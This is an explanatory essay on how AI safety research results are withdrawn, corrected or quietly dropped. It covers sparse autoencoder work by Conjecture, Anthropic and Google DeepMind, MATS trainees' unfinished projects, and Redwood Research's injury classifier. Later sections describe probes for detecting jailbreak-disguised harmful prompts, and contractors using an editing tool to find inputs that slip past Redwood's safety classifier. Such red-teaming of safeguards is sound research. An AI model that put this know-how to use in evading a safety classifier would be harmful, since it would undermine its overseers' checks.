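Authors can withdraw their own papers from arXiv, with a short comment explaining why. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 papers withdrawn up to September 2024, about 0.5% of everything on the server. They used GPT-4 to sort the comments by reason, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 1,620. Critical errors accounted for 6,018 withdrawals, or about 40%, so counting every withdrawal as an admission of error would more than double the true number. Authors withdrew another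 3,143 papers because the work was incomplete and 2,843 because another publication had absorbed it.

Withdrawal is rare in the fields closest to alignment, at 1.3% for machine learning and 1.5% for computer vision, compared with 4.7% for combinatorics and 8.0% for differential geometry. These lower rates are weak evidence that machine learning papers are more reliable. An error in a proof can leave the theorem unproved, whereas a bug in an experiment often leaves a smaller effect that the authors can still defend. The survey of scientists also suggests that many authors with serious doubts about their work never withdraw it. A low withdrawal rate on the forums would be equally weak evidence that the posts are sound.

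Withdrawal comments often don't specify the error. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a paper withdrawn "due to some mistakes", and its final dataset of withdrawals with a clearly specified error has only 1,225 of the 6,018 cases. Readers can still open the earlier versions of a withdrawn paper, and authors grant arXiv a licence that *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) describes as perpetual and irrevocable. But a forum author can rewrite a sentence without posting a notice, so a count of update notices would miss some corrections.

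Journals can go further and retract a paper, which formally announces that nobody should rely on it, but many readers never find out. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* checked 120 retracted papers and found that 98 had at least one public copy clearly labelled as retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median was one late citation, but a single paper received 637 of the 2,210.

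People who cite a retracted paper seldom mention the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited papers after the year of their retraction. Only 722 of the passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Acknowledgement is more common for notorious papers. An earlier study it describes found that 72% of citations from 2011 to 2018 to Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism acknowledged the retraction. Few interim reports will be notorious enough for people who cite them to mention a retraction that often.

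Studies disagree about whether retraction reduces citations. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 238 of 792 retracted articles had more citations after retraction than before, and concludes that retraction made no difference. But citations accumulate over time, so the comparison is fair only if both periods are equally long. Hsiao and Schneider describe another study that compared equal periods for 250 retracted papers and found that citations fell for 240 of them. Some of that fall could have happened without retraction, since most papers attract fewer citations as they get older.

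Forums have no editor to issue a retraction, so a false claim stands until its author withdraws it. A notice at the top of the post then reaches everyone who opens the link, but not people who quote the result from memory or from a later paper. Journal readers can check OpenAlex, the citation database behind the random sample, which flags 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, but forum posts have no comparable register.

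## From report to paper: the sparse autoencoder report of 2022

The oldest of the four labelled reports also has the best-documented history. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted it on 13 December 2022, and within ten months two teams had published papers using its method. All three worked at Conjecture, which had changed its publishing policy three weeks earlier, and none was a trainee.

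In *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture announced that it would publish faster to get outside criticism sooner, even if some posts turned out imperfect or stupid. Its staff now thought it had been a mistake to spend months polishing earlier work, which they had done partly because they overestimated how much it would help with fundraising and partly to avoid embarrassing themselves. They had also concluded from talking to other interpretability researchers that a lot of useful knowledge came from short experiments that nobody had written up.

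### The experiment on toy data

The individual numbers in an activation often have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one number in a small Anthropic model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has numbers by giving each feature its own direction. A list of 256 numbers allows only 256 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at once, the overlap between their directions causes little interference.

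Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might find these directions, but we can't check their answer on a real model because nobody knows its true features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions. For each activation, they switched on about five of the 512, gave each a random strength between 0 and 1, and added them up. Then they trained an SAE on the sums alone to see whether it would recover the original directions.

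In symbols, x is an activation of h numbers, c is the SAE's list of J weights, D is its set of J learned directions, and Dc is the reconstruction. Training minimizes the loss

L = (1/h) ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_J|)

The first term is the average squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of the weights, and α sets how strongly it counts. If α is too low, the SAE uses many directions at once. If it is too high, the SAE uses almost none and reconstructs badly.

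The team scored the result by finding the learned direction closest to each true feature and computing the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for directions at right angles. They then averaged the cosines over all 512 features.

The method worked, which slightly surprised them, because an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well using the wrong directions. Theirs found the right ones for values of α from about 0.03 to 0.3, and with a dictionary (the set of learned directions) between one and eight times the size of the true set. This was the result they most wanted to share. It meant other researchers could start with a very simple tool, at least on toy data.

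Commenters soon found weaknesses in the toy data. The team had wanted some features to occur together, as they do in language. One reader worked out that the procedure correlated only how often each feature occurred, so knowing that one was active gave no information about the others, and one of the authors agreed. Other readers thought that two features per dimension made the test too easy.

### The language model and the figure of 100,000

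The team then tried the method on a language model they had trained themselves, which had six layers and 31 million parameters. A running list of 256 numbers, called the residual stream, passed from layer to layer, and each layer contained a block of 1,024 neurons called an MLP. The team trained SAEs on the MLP activations.

The language model's true features were unknown, so the researchers needed indirect signs that a dictionary was the right size. The toy data had suggested three, but these gave conflicting results on the language model.

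| Sign | Pattern in the toy data | Result on the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead directions, which never activate | They appeared once the dictionary was larger than the true set | None, even with 102,400 directions |
| Shape of the loss | It stayed flat over a range of penalties when the dictionary was large enough | A sharp drop at around 1,024 directions and a flat region at around 32,000 |
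| Similarity between dictionaries of different sizes | It was high when both were large enough | Never above about 0.4 out of 1 |

The estimate of over 100,000 features comes from the first row alone. If dead directions appear only when a dictionary has directions to spare, and a dictionary of 102,400 had none, then the model might have more than 102,400 features. That would be over 400 for each dimension of the residual stream, or 100 for each MLP neuron. The third row should have made anyone cautious, because dictionaries that had found the true features would have resembled one another much more closely. (Even on the toy data this sign was doubtful. A reader pointed out in June 2023 that the highest similarity seemed to belong to a dictionary half the right size.)

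Sharkey, Braun and Millidge called the evidence very weak, told readers to treat the plot with great caution, and listed other explanations, such as noise in the data or SAEs that had not finished training. They added that if the figure was about right, extracting the features of the largest models could cost more than training the models.

Two details of the set-up also give reason to doubt the figure. The team stored about 15 million activations, only about 150 for each direction in the largest dictionary. They also counted a direction as dead only if it was silent for the last 3,000 training batches, or 768,000 activations, compared with 128,000 in the toy experiment. A direction that responded once in 700,000 activations, perhaps to noise, would have counted as alive.

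### The update of April 2023

In the slides they posted the following April, Sharkey and colleagues made the toy data harder, with eight features per dimension instead of two. They also used a much smaller language model, which still had six layers but a width of 16 instead of 256. The SAEs took its 64-dimensional MLP activations as input.

The plots for the toy data and the language model now looked much more alike. The team suspected that the earlier mismatch came from severe undertraining of the first SAEs. They now estimated that the layer they studied had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which roughly 600 were easy to label, though they called this estimate very, very tentative. One feature responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The slides list a random sample of 31 features with labels, and the team marked six as having, or possibly having, more than one meaning and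 one as possibly broken. A few others look doubtful too, such as a feature for the word "parking" and the token "Im".

The figures of 100,000 and 600 describe models of very different sizes, so the second should not be read as a correction of the first. The ratio of features to MLP neurons is easier to compare, and the estimate of it fell from more than 100 to between 8 and 16. At the lower ratio, the original model would have had about 8,000 to 16,000 features in that layer, though the ratio may not be the same at both sizes.

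### The finished paper

People who had not written the report did most of the work that followed. Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs Smith and Robert Huben replicated parts of it. A replication of the toy experiment appeared on the forums on 2 June 2023, and one on small language models appeared two weeks later. Conjecture had left its code out of the report to save time, and the code was proprietary, so the replicators wrote and released their own. More posts followed in July.

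*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues), first posted to arXiv on 15 September 2023, cites the report as its motivation. Cunningham thanks MATS for its help and is the only author to list it as an affiliation. Riggs Smith and Huben had grants, Ewart was at the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and Sharkey, who supervised the project, had moved to Apollo Research. Braun and Millidge were not authors. The report was therefore absorbed into a paper by a mostly new team, only one of whom can be identified as a trainee.

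Cunningham and colleagues presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. It then appeared at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). The paper would have been hard to connect to the original post through an automated search, because the title and first author are different, the first author changes again between versions, and Logan Riggs Smith appears as Logan Riggs in one place and Logan Smith in another.

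The paper kept the basic design of the SAE but changed the loss. In the report, the penalty per unit of weight was α/J, so it fell as the dictionary size J grew. With α at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.0002 for a dictionary of 512 directions and about 0.000001 for one of 102,400. To favour few active directions as strongly in the larger dictionary, the team would have had to raise α two-hundredfold. This probably explains much of why larger dictionaries seemed to need a larger α.

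A commenter on the 2022 post had suspected this kind of division, which the published formula left out. One of the authors confirmed it and added the missing terms to the post, but defended the choice as practical. The new team applied a penalty of α per unit of weight, whatever the size of the dictionary.

They also moved from MLP activations to the residual stream, and from a private model to two public ones, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They asked whether the directions were easier to interpret than those found by other methods, instead of estimating how many features a model has. GPT-4 read passages that activated a direction and wrote a description of it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict how strongly the direction would activate on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five directions in one dictionary scored 0.33,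 −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description that scored 0.55 was about words beginning with "w", and the −0.11 description was a vague one about actions.

On average, SAE directions scored well above the baselines, which included random directions and the individual numbers in the model's activations. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The reconstructions also lost information. When the team replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 40 is equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

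*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features* changed one claim in its abstract soon after publication. An earlier version reported precise model editing, such as removing a model's ability to predict pronouns with less disruption than earlier techniques caused. The version of 4 October replaced this with a narrower claim about locating the features responsible for the model's behaviour on one task.

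### Anthropic's parallel paper

Bricken and colleagues at the company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on the same day, 4 October. They used MLP activations, as in the 2022 report. Their language model was simpler, with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, but they trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations. Even for their largest dictionary, of 131,072 directions, that is about 61,000 activations per direction, roughly 400 times as many as Conjecture had. They found that more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret, which fits the suspicion that Conjecture's SAEs were undertrained.

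| Work | Authors | Language model | What the SAE read | Estimated number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, December 2022 | Conjecture staff | 6 layers, width 256 | 1,024 MLP neurons | Over 100,000 |
| Update, April 2023 | The same three | 6 layers, width 16 | 64 MLP neurons | 512 to 1,024 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | One MATS trainee, three others and Sharkey | 6 or 24 layers, width 512 or 1,024 | Mainly the residual stream | None |
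| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Anthropic staff | 1 layer, width 128 | 512 MLP neurons | None |

Neither paper revived the estimate of 100,000, and both gave reasons to doubt the method behind it. When Cunningham and colleagues tried MLP activations, they sometimes found so many dead directions that less than half of a dictionary twice the size of the MLP was usable. By the report's rule, that model had fewer than two features per neuron. Bricken and colleagues treated dead directions as a training problem and reset them so that they could learn something else. Neel Nanda, who replicated the Anthropic work and contributed a comment to the paper, found no dead directions in his SAE, but more than half of its directions activated on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare directions detected the same thing, so a dictionary can be full of near-copies even when none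 of its directions are dead.

Both teams also questioned whether there is a true number of features to find. In the report, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had looked for a point at which the dictionary was the right size. Cunningham and colleagues saw only a smooth trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations. Bricken and colleagues thought that, on some theories, the correct number of features might not be well defined. But they shared the worry of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge that training an SAE for a very large model could cost more than training the model itself.

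Anthropic's project did not start because of the report. An Anthropic researcher commented under the 2022 post that the company was already working on something very similar. Bricken and colleagues describe the two lines of work as parallel responses to an earlier Anthropic paper, which had suggested looking for superposed features with this family of methods.

The teams were in contact, though. The report thanks Trenton Bricken, later the first author of the Anthropic paper, for comments, and Bricken had replicated the toy experiment by June 2023. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options, but they mistakenly describe the report's six-layer language model as having one layer. Huben, a co-author of the other paper, was unsure in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) how directly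 the report had inspired Anthropic. Huben thought both teams had been pleasantly surprised to discover the overlap, which served as a kind of replication.

### Sharkey's review

After both papers were out, Sharkey reviewed the report in its comments section. The review was fairly positive overall. Sharkey estimated that the report had brought this line of interpretability research forward by 0.1 to 4 months, and also listed three regrets.

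Sharkey now called dividing the penalty by the size of the dictionary "pretty silly", and said Riggs Smith had probably spotted the problem during work on the later paper. The language-model results had been underwhelming, probably because the SAEs were undertrained. Sharkey also regretted giving a specific number of features, because many people seemed to have read too much into it despite the warnings. Leaving out the number, or all the language-model results, might have prevented this.

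The review also raised a problem that the report had passed on to both papers. Because the L1 penalty charges for the size of each weight, an SAE should systematically make its weights too small. In the replies, a reader explained this with an SAE that has a single feature and has to reconstruct the number 2. If it guesses x, its loss is the squared error plus the size of the guess:

(2 − x)² + x

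The correct answer, x = 2, has a loss of 2, but x = 1.5 has a lower loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. Setting the derivative, −2(2 − x) + 1, to zero shows that the minimum is at x = 1.5, so the SAE minimizes its loss with a value 25% below the correct one.

More generally, if the true value is a and the penalty is λx, the best guess is a − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. Every feature's strength shrinks by the same amount unless it reaches zero first, so weak features lose a larger share. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 loses 25% of its strength, one of strength 0.6 loses 83%, and one of strength 0.4 vanishes. A larger dictionary or more training data wouldn't remove this effect, because the loss is lowest at the wrong answer. Sharkey reported that other researchers had seen the undershoot in practice, but cited only private correspondence.

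### Did the outcome vindicate quick publication?

Sharkey thought Conjecture had received undue criticism for its policy of publishing quick, scrappy results, and argued that the two papers partly vindicated the policy. Sharkey also argued that some of its benefits take a long time to become visible. The timing supports this second point, since *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* appeared in June 2023, three months before the first of the papers, when the report still looked like an unfinished experiment with a weak result on real data.

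The case for quick publication as a general policy is much weaker. Sharkey chose this post after it had succeeded, and the same policy also produces posts that nobody uses and posts that mislead people. One success can show that the policy is sometimes worthwhile, but not that it is worthwhile on average.

Suppose a company publishes 20 quick reports and 100 people spend an hour reading each one. If 19 lead nowhere, reading them takes 1,900 hours, or about 12 months of one person's working time. Suppose the last report speeds up ten researchers by 0.1 to 4 months each, which is Sharkey's estimate. The total gain is then between one and 40 months of work, so publishing quick reports could either waste time overall or save a lot of it. The numbers of reports, readers and researchers are invented.

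The lower half of the range also seems more plausible because Anthropic was already working on the same idea. The report's clearest effect was on Cunningham and colleagues, who might not have started their work without it. The value of the progress depends on how useful SAEs are, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave them lower priority in 2025.

The critics' evidence against quick publication isn't good either. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* examines three Conjecture outputs as representative. Two are research posts, one on language models as simulators and one on a geometric approach to interpretability. Both predate the policy, and Conjecture's retrospective describes them as projects on which it had spent too long. They may well be weak research, but they aren't evidence that publishing quickly made Conjecture's research worse. A fair test would include everything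 the company posted under the policy and estimate what would have happened if it had waited.

Other researchers could replicate the report's toy result and build on it, and they would have started sooner if Conjecture had released the code. But the language-model half of the report contained the estimate that Sharkey later regretted. Conjecture could have published the toy experiment just as quickly and withheld the estimate until the team had trained the SAEs for longer.

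## How projects stop, openly or in silence

The 2022 SAE report led to a paper, even though two of the report's three authors took no part in writing it, because a new team picked up the work. If the authors move on and nobody takes over, the project stops, and someone who finds the post years later may be unable to find out why.

The reason matters to that reader, because a failed follow-up experiment casts doubt on the post and a new job does not.

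| Why the project ended | What a reader would probably see |
|---|---|
| A later experiment gave a negative result | Perhaps only the first post, though a thorough negative result can become a post or paper of its own |
| The effect was too small for a paper | The first post, and perhaps a link to code or rough notes |
| Someone else published first | Another team's paper with much the same result, which the authors may mention in a comment |
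| The funding or programme ended | A last post close to the end date |
| An author took a job | A new employer on the author's later papers, often with a new subject |
| The authors lost faith in the method | More work from the same people, but with different tools |

These traces are easy to misread. An author whose last post appears in the final week of a programme may have run out of money, been about to start a job, or just seen their method fail. All three could be true at once, since a team with a weak result has less reason to look for another grant. Readers mostly have to rely on authors to explain why a project stopped, and a few authors have done so in detail.

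### Google DeepMind's progress updates

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is an established group, but its first progress update, from 2024, contained early steps, small investigations, replications and negative results that did not yet meet the team's bar for a paper. The team hoped to turn the more promising ones into papers later. Its main goals at the time were to train SAEs on larger models and to understand SAEs better.

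In some of the notes, the team announced that it had stopped a small piece of work. For example, it had tried SAEs on two kinds of toy model, hoping that experiments would run faster and that the right answer would be known. It ran into various difficulties with one kind and found the other too simple to stand in for a language model. The team explained this in two short paragraphs, which anyone with the same idea could learn from.

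*Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (full version, 2024) describes an attempt to make GPT-2 XL write angrily. Adding a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for anger to the model's activations worked better than an existing steering vector. But when the aim was to make the model write about weddings, a vector built from hand-picked SAE features did much worse than the original steering vector. The team still called the work one of the first successes for SAEs in controlling a language model.

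A year later, on 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues posted a far less hopeful second update, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had tested whether SAEs could compete with simpler tools at detecting prompts in which a user asks for harmful help, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak. They chose this task because people outside interpretability would care about it.

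The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each of the h numbers in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_h x_h

A high score means that the prompt is probably harmful. The SAE version is a similar sum, but over only one or a few of the SAE's features. The team expected this restriction to help the probe cope better with unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples, whereas a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have to use the ones that concern harm.

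The researchers trained their probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 more of the same kind. A harder test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The researchers counted some prompts as harmless even though they contained a harmful request, because they asked only for something innocent, such as a copy of the text in capitals. All the activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

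The linear probe was almost perfect. The chance that it gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one was 1.0 on both sets of familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples properly. Probes using about 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

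The SAEs came from an earlier release and had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, so the team trained them further on chats, which closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. It scored lower than a probe trained on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones (0.039 with the extra SAE training). The SAE was evidently discarding information that the probe needed.

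Still, this was one task on one model, and a baseline of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement, so the experiment could hardly have shown that SAEs were better. Inspecting the SAE features also helped the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team cleaned up the data, which presumably made the linear probe more reliable too.

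Smith and colleagues acknowledged that one result could settle little. "Harmful intent" might not break down into a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly, or their SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly. They said the probing results alone would not have changed the team's direction. But other groups had reported disappointing results on probing, steering and making models forget things, and convincing successes were rare.

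One of the studies they cited, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested SAE probes on a much wider range of datasets. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind update, so the two studies are less independent than they might appear. The paper was accepted at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, which shows that a negative result can still be published.

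The DeepMind team announced that it would give basic research on SAEs lower priority. It thought the field had probably invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless or tell everyone else to stop. The team would consider returning if somebody made real progress on the main problems with SAEs or if it found an especially promising direction. The announcement is about as informative as an announced stop can be, because it includes the experiment, the doubts about it and the conditions for starting again.

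### What the team has said since

The team became more critical of its own work over the following months. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, it said that it had made "significant tactical errors" during 2024. It had spent much of that year improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. It felt it had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. In hindsight, it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks from the start.

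The team still considered SAEs good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. It recommended building a dataset and using simpler methods when researchers can state their question in advance.

Google DeepMind's team also kept releasing SAEs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe a large public collection for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They cite a surge of recent work using SAEs as their reason for making it. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team confirmed that basic research on SAEs remained a low priority but hoped the collection would be useful to others. Someone who read only the title of the March update could easily have thought the team had given up on SAEs altogether.

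Gemma Scope 2 also seems to include part of that update. One note in the update dealt with SAE features that are active on more than about 10% of tokens and often have no recognizable meaning. The team found that it could largely remove them by penalizing features that are active too often. It did not consider this result a good fit for a paper, but within a year the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, a major release, had a frequency penalty for the same purpose.

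Judging by its post titles, the team has since moved further from SAEs. Google DeepMind's list of posts, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, includes five informal ones from June 2026, none with SAEs in the title. In one of them, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team found that most of the safety-related behaviour it measured in two Gemini models came from the early stages of training. It warned readers not to assume the same of other companies' models or future Gemini versions. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that DeepMind's wider safety team now focused more on "landing things in production". None of these posts withdraws the 2025 explanation, which is still the best account of why the SAE work slowed down.

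### Boris the Brave's failed projects

In June 2025, an independent researcher who writes as Boris the Brave posted *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, which describes three projects that ended without a paper. Boris was on sabbatical and learning AI safety by doing short projects, mostly alone.

The first was about how language models multiply. Earlier work had found that some models add numbers by representing them partly as angles. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, a model could in principle multiply by taking logarithms and adding them the same way. Boris found a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of a number, but removing it had no significant effect on the model, and there was no sign of the angles. Boris concluded that models probably multiply in a different way, partly because logarithms are awkward for this type of network to compute.

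For the second project, Boris trained small networks to memorize random true-or-false facts. They could store about two bits per parameter, so a network with 1,000 parameters could hold roughly 2,000 facts. Boris later learned that this was already a standard result in machine learning and decided that confirming it was not worth a full write-up. The networks also exploited coincidences in the random facts, which suggested why memorized facts are so hard to interpret, but Boris could not turn this into anything conclusive.

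The third project involved a variant of the SAE that needs less compute, from a paper its author had shared with Boris in advance. Boris reduced its reconstruction error by 10% but was not convinced the features were good enough to justify more time, and he had several other things to do.

Several of the reasons in the table apply here, sometimes to the same project. The memorization result was both small and already known, and the SAE variant was dropped because of both doubt and competing work. Boris explained this in a few paragraphs, which an outsider could not have worked out from an abandoned code repository.

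A commenter thought "failed" was too harsh, because each project had a short write-up and code, which was more than most failed projects produce. The commenter was even more curious about ideas that had been dropped earlier and embarrassing mistakes that other newcomers could avoid, and pointed Boris to a new paper that used the same SAE variant on image models. The commenter later noticed that the code for Boris's third project was private, so an open explanation does not guarantee that others can check the work.

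Boris replied that they had not expected anyone to read the projects in such depth. The sequel, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*, replaced "failed" with "minor" in its title after complaints about the first one. By then Boris had joined MATS and was working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, on a project that was not ready to write about because Redwood has a high bar for publication. Boris was also turning an earlier blog post into a paper submission. Without the sequel, outsiders could not have distinguished either project from one that had stopped.

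### Why trainees go quiet

Trainees have more reasons than most researchers to stop a project without explanation. Their time is short, and fellows who stayed for the 2024 MATS extension generally felt that they had been far from publishable results after ten weeks. A fellow who left at that point would often have had an unfinished project and no salary to support them while they finished it.

The extension only postponed this problem for some fellows. About five months after it ended, 3 of the 18 who answered MATS's follow-up were out of work. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 4% to 41%. MATS did not report what happened to those three fellows' research, but someone applying for jobs has less time to write up an old project and may no longer have access to the computers it needs.

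Even fellows with something to do next were often unsure how long it would last. In a separate survey of 16 fellows near the end of the extension, 30% to 50% raised worries about funding and stability, including the cost of computing and dependence on grants. A similar share mentioned visas or location. An alumnus of an earlier round told MATS that short-term grants had proved too stressful. Another had become a postdoctoral researcher on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time. A project could easily fade away in those circumstances without anybody deciding to end it.

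Some trainees also doubt that a post will do much good. One alumnus with about ten project ideas wanted to choose those that connected with other people's research, rather than "get some LW [LessWrong] upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion". Since this fear is about work that has been written up, posting does not fully solve the problem. The fear could also discourage people from writing up disappointing results, which will probably get fewer upvotes.

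MATS describes a case in which new fellows set out to extend a previous fellow's research without knowing about that person's work. MATS thinks an early introduction could have saved them several weeks of a ten-week programme. It does not say whether the earlier fellow had published anything, so this may not have been a silent drop. If anything, that makes the case more worrying, because the earlier fellow was an alumnus whom MATS staff could have contacted, and the new fellows still did not hear about the work. A stranger at another organization would have had even less chance of hearing about an experiment that nobody had posted.

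### Why silence is hard to count

Waiting longer before counting a project as silently dropped avoids some mistakes, but a two-year wait would leave out all recent projects. Even then, a dropped project would look the same as one waiting for an organization's approval to publish, as Boris's work with Redwood might have been.

Asking authors whether a project has ended would be more reliable than searching for follow-ups, but even they may not know. Someone who puts a project aside for a new job may intend to return to it, and it may never officially end. A survey could ask authors when they last worked on the project and whether any later experiment had changed their view of the result, but it would probably miss people who have left the field.

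Projects that never reached the forums are even harder to trace, because no search of LessWrong could find them. An interim report at least leaves a post to start from, but an idea that failed in its second week may exist only in a private notebook. The commenter on Boris's list wanted to hear about these unposted projects.

### Dropping a project and failing to say so

There is a good case for abandoning weak projects quickly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to find out in the first two weeks whether an idea is promising, and abandons it if not. It advises researchers to set a time limit in advance and, ideally, to review progress with somebody outside the project. If they want to continue without a practical test of their idea, they should set a second limit and not extend it. The team warns that they can otherwise lose many months on something that leads nowhere.

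A ten-week programme has room for five two-week attempts. A fellow who dropped four of them and finished with one promising result would have used the time well, but a count of projects would show an 80% failure rate. A low completion rate could therefore reflect good judgement, and a programme that tried to raise it might encourage fellows to persist with bad ideas.

The two-week limit can also end good projects. DeepMind's post describes a project led by Christina Lu, a MATS fellow working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, on the "Assistant" character that a language model adopts in conversation. The team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before it found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can be more patient because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue.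 That may be right, but a trainee cannot easily tell in week two whether an idea is bad or needs more time.

This argument is about when to stop a project, and it gives no reason to keep quiet about the project afterwards. If anything, researchers who drop projects quickly should have more to report, because they try more things.

Reporting a dead end usually takes little time. Suppose a short note takes an hour to write and 20 people spend three minutes each reading it, for two hours in total. If it stops one researcher from spending two 40-hour weeks on the same dead end, it saves 80 hours, so the note is worth writing if the chance of that is more than one in 40. These numbers are invented, but MATS's estimate of several weeks suggests that the possible saving is realistic. However, the time saved is someone else's, so authors who are busy or embarrassed have little reason to write the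 note.

A more serious objection is that a careless note could lead others to give up on something worth trying, if a team writes that an idea did not work when the real problem was a bug. Smith and colleagues, with far more resources than a trainee, found it extremely hard to distinguish the fundamental flaws of SAEs from the fixable ones. The best protection is to state how long the team worked on the idea and what it tried. "We spent two weeks on one small model and saw no effect" would discourage few people from trying a larger one.

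Authors who have promised a follow-up have the strongest reason to announce that they have stopped. A reader who sees the next experiments listed in an interim report may decide not to run them, believing that the authors already are. A sentence at the top of the post, saying that the project has ended and whether the results had anything to do with it, would let that reader go ahead.

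## How authors correct their own posts

Some authors add a sentence at the top of an old post, usually because they have changed their minds about something in it. Three well-documented cases, none involving a trainee, come from Redwood Research, which had overstated a result; a researcher at Conjecture, who was wrong about how OpenAI had trained a model; and Anthropic's interpretability team, which had recommended a technique that it dropped within three months.

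### Redwood's injury classifier

In May 2022, Redwood posted the results of its first project on adversarial training, the practice of searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them. The team presented the work as a first step and listed what it hoped to do next, though the post summarized a full paper and so was not strictly an interim report.

Redwood wanted to build a system that would never make one particular kind of mistake, as practice for a future in which a single mistake by an AI could be a catastrophe. It used injuries in stories as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, blocked the new sentence if it seemed to introduce an injury, defined as anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise.

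Without the classifier, about 2.4% of the new sentences contained an injury. Redwood estimated that the classifier reduced this to 0.003% before any adversarial training and 0.002% afterwards. The team also paid contractors to look for injuries that the classifier would miss. The contractors used an editing tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. With it, they took 13 minutes to find a failure before adversarial training and 26 minutes afterwards.

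The fall from 2.4% to 0.003%, about 800-fold, came from ordinary training and a very strict threshold, not from adversarial training. The classifier blocked any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, and so rejected over half of what the language model proposed.

Adversarial training could explain only the last step, from 0.003% to 0.002%, a difference of about one example in a test set of 100,033. In the revised version of the full paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the classifiers from before and after adversarial training each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the test set. With two misses, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.0002% to 0.007%, so the test could not have detected a modest improvement.

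Redwood mentioned in the post that the error bars were large, but one commenter still congratulated the team on reducing failures by three orders of magnitude. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked whether the project had worked. He had hoped for a method that would make failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, and Redwood had only doubled the time it took to find one. A Redwood researcher replied that they had hoped for more too, and wished the post had discussed this.

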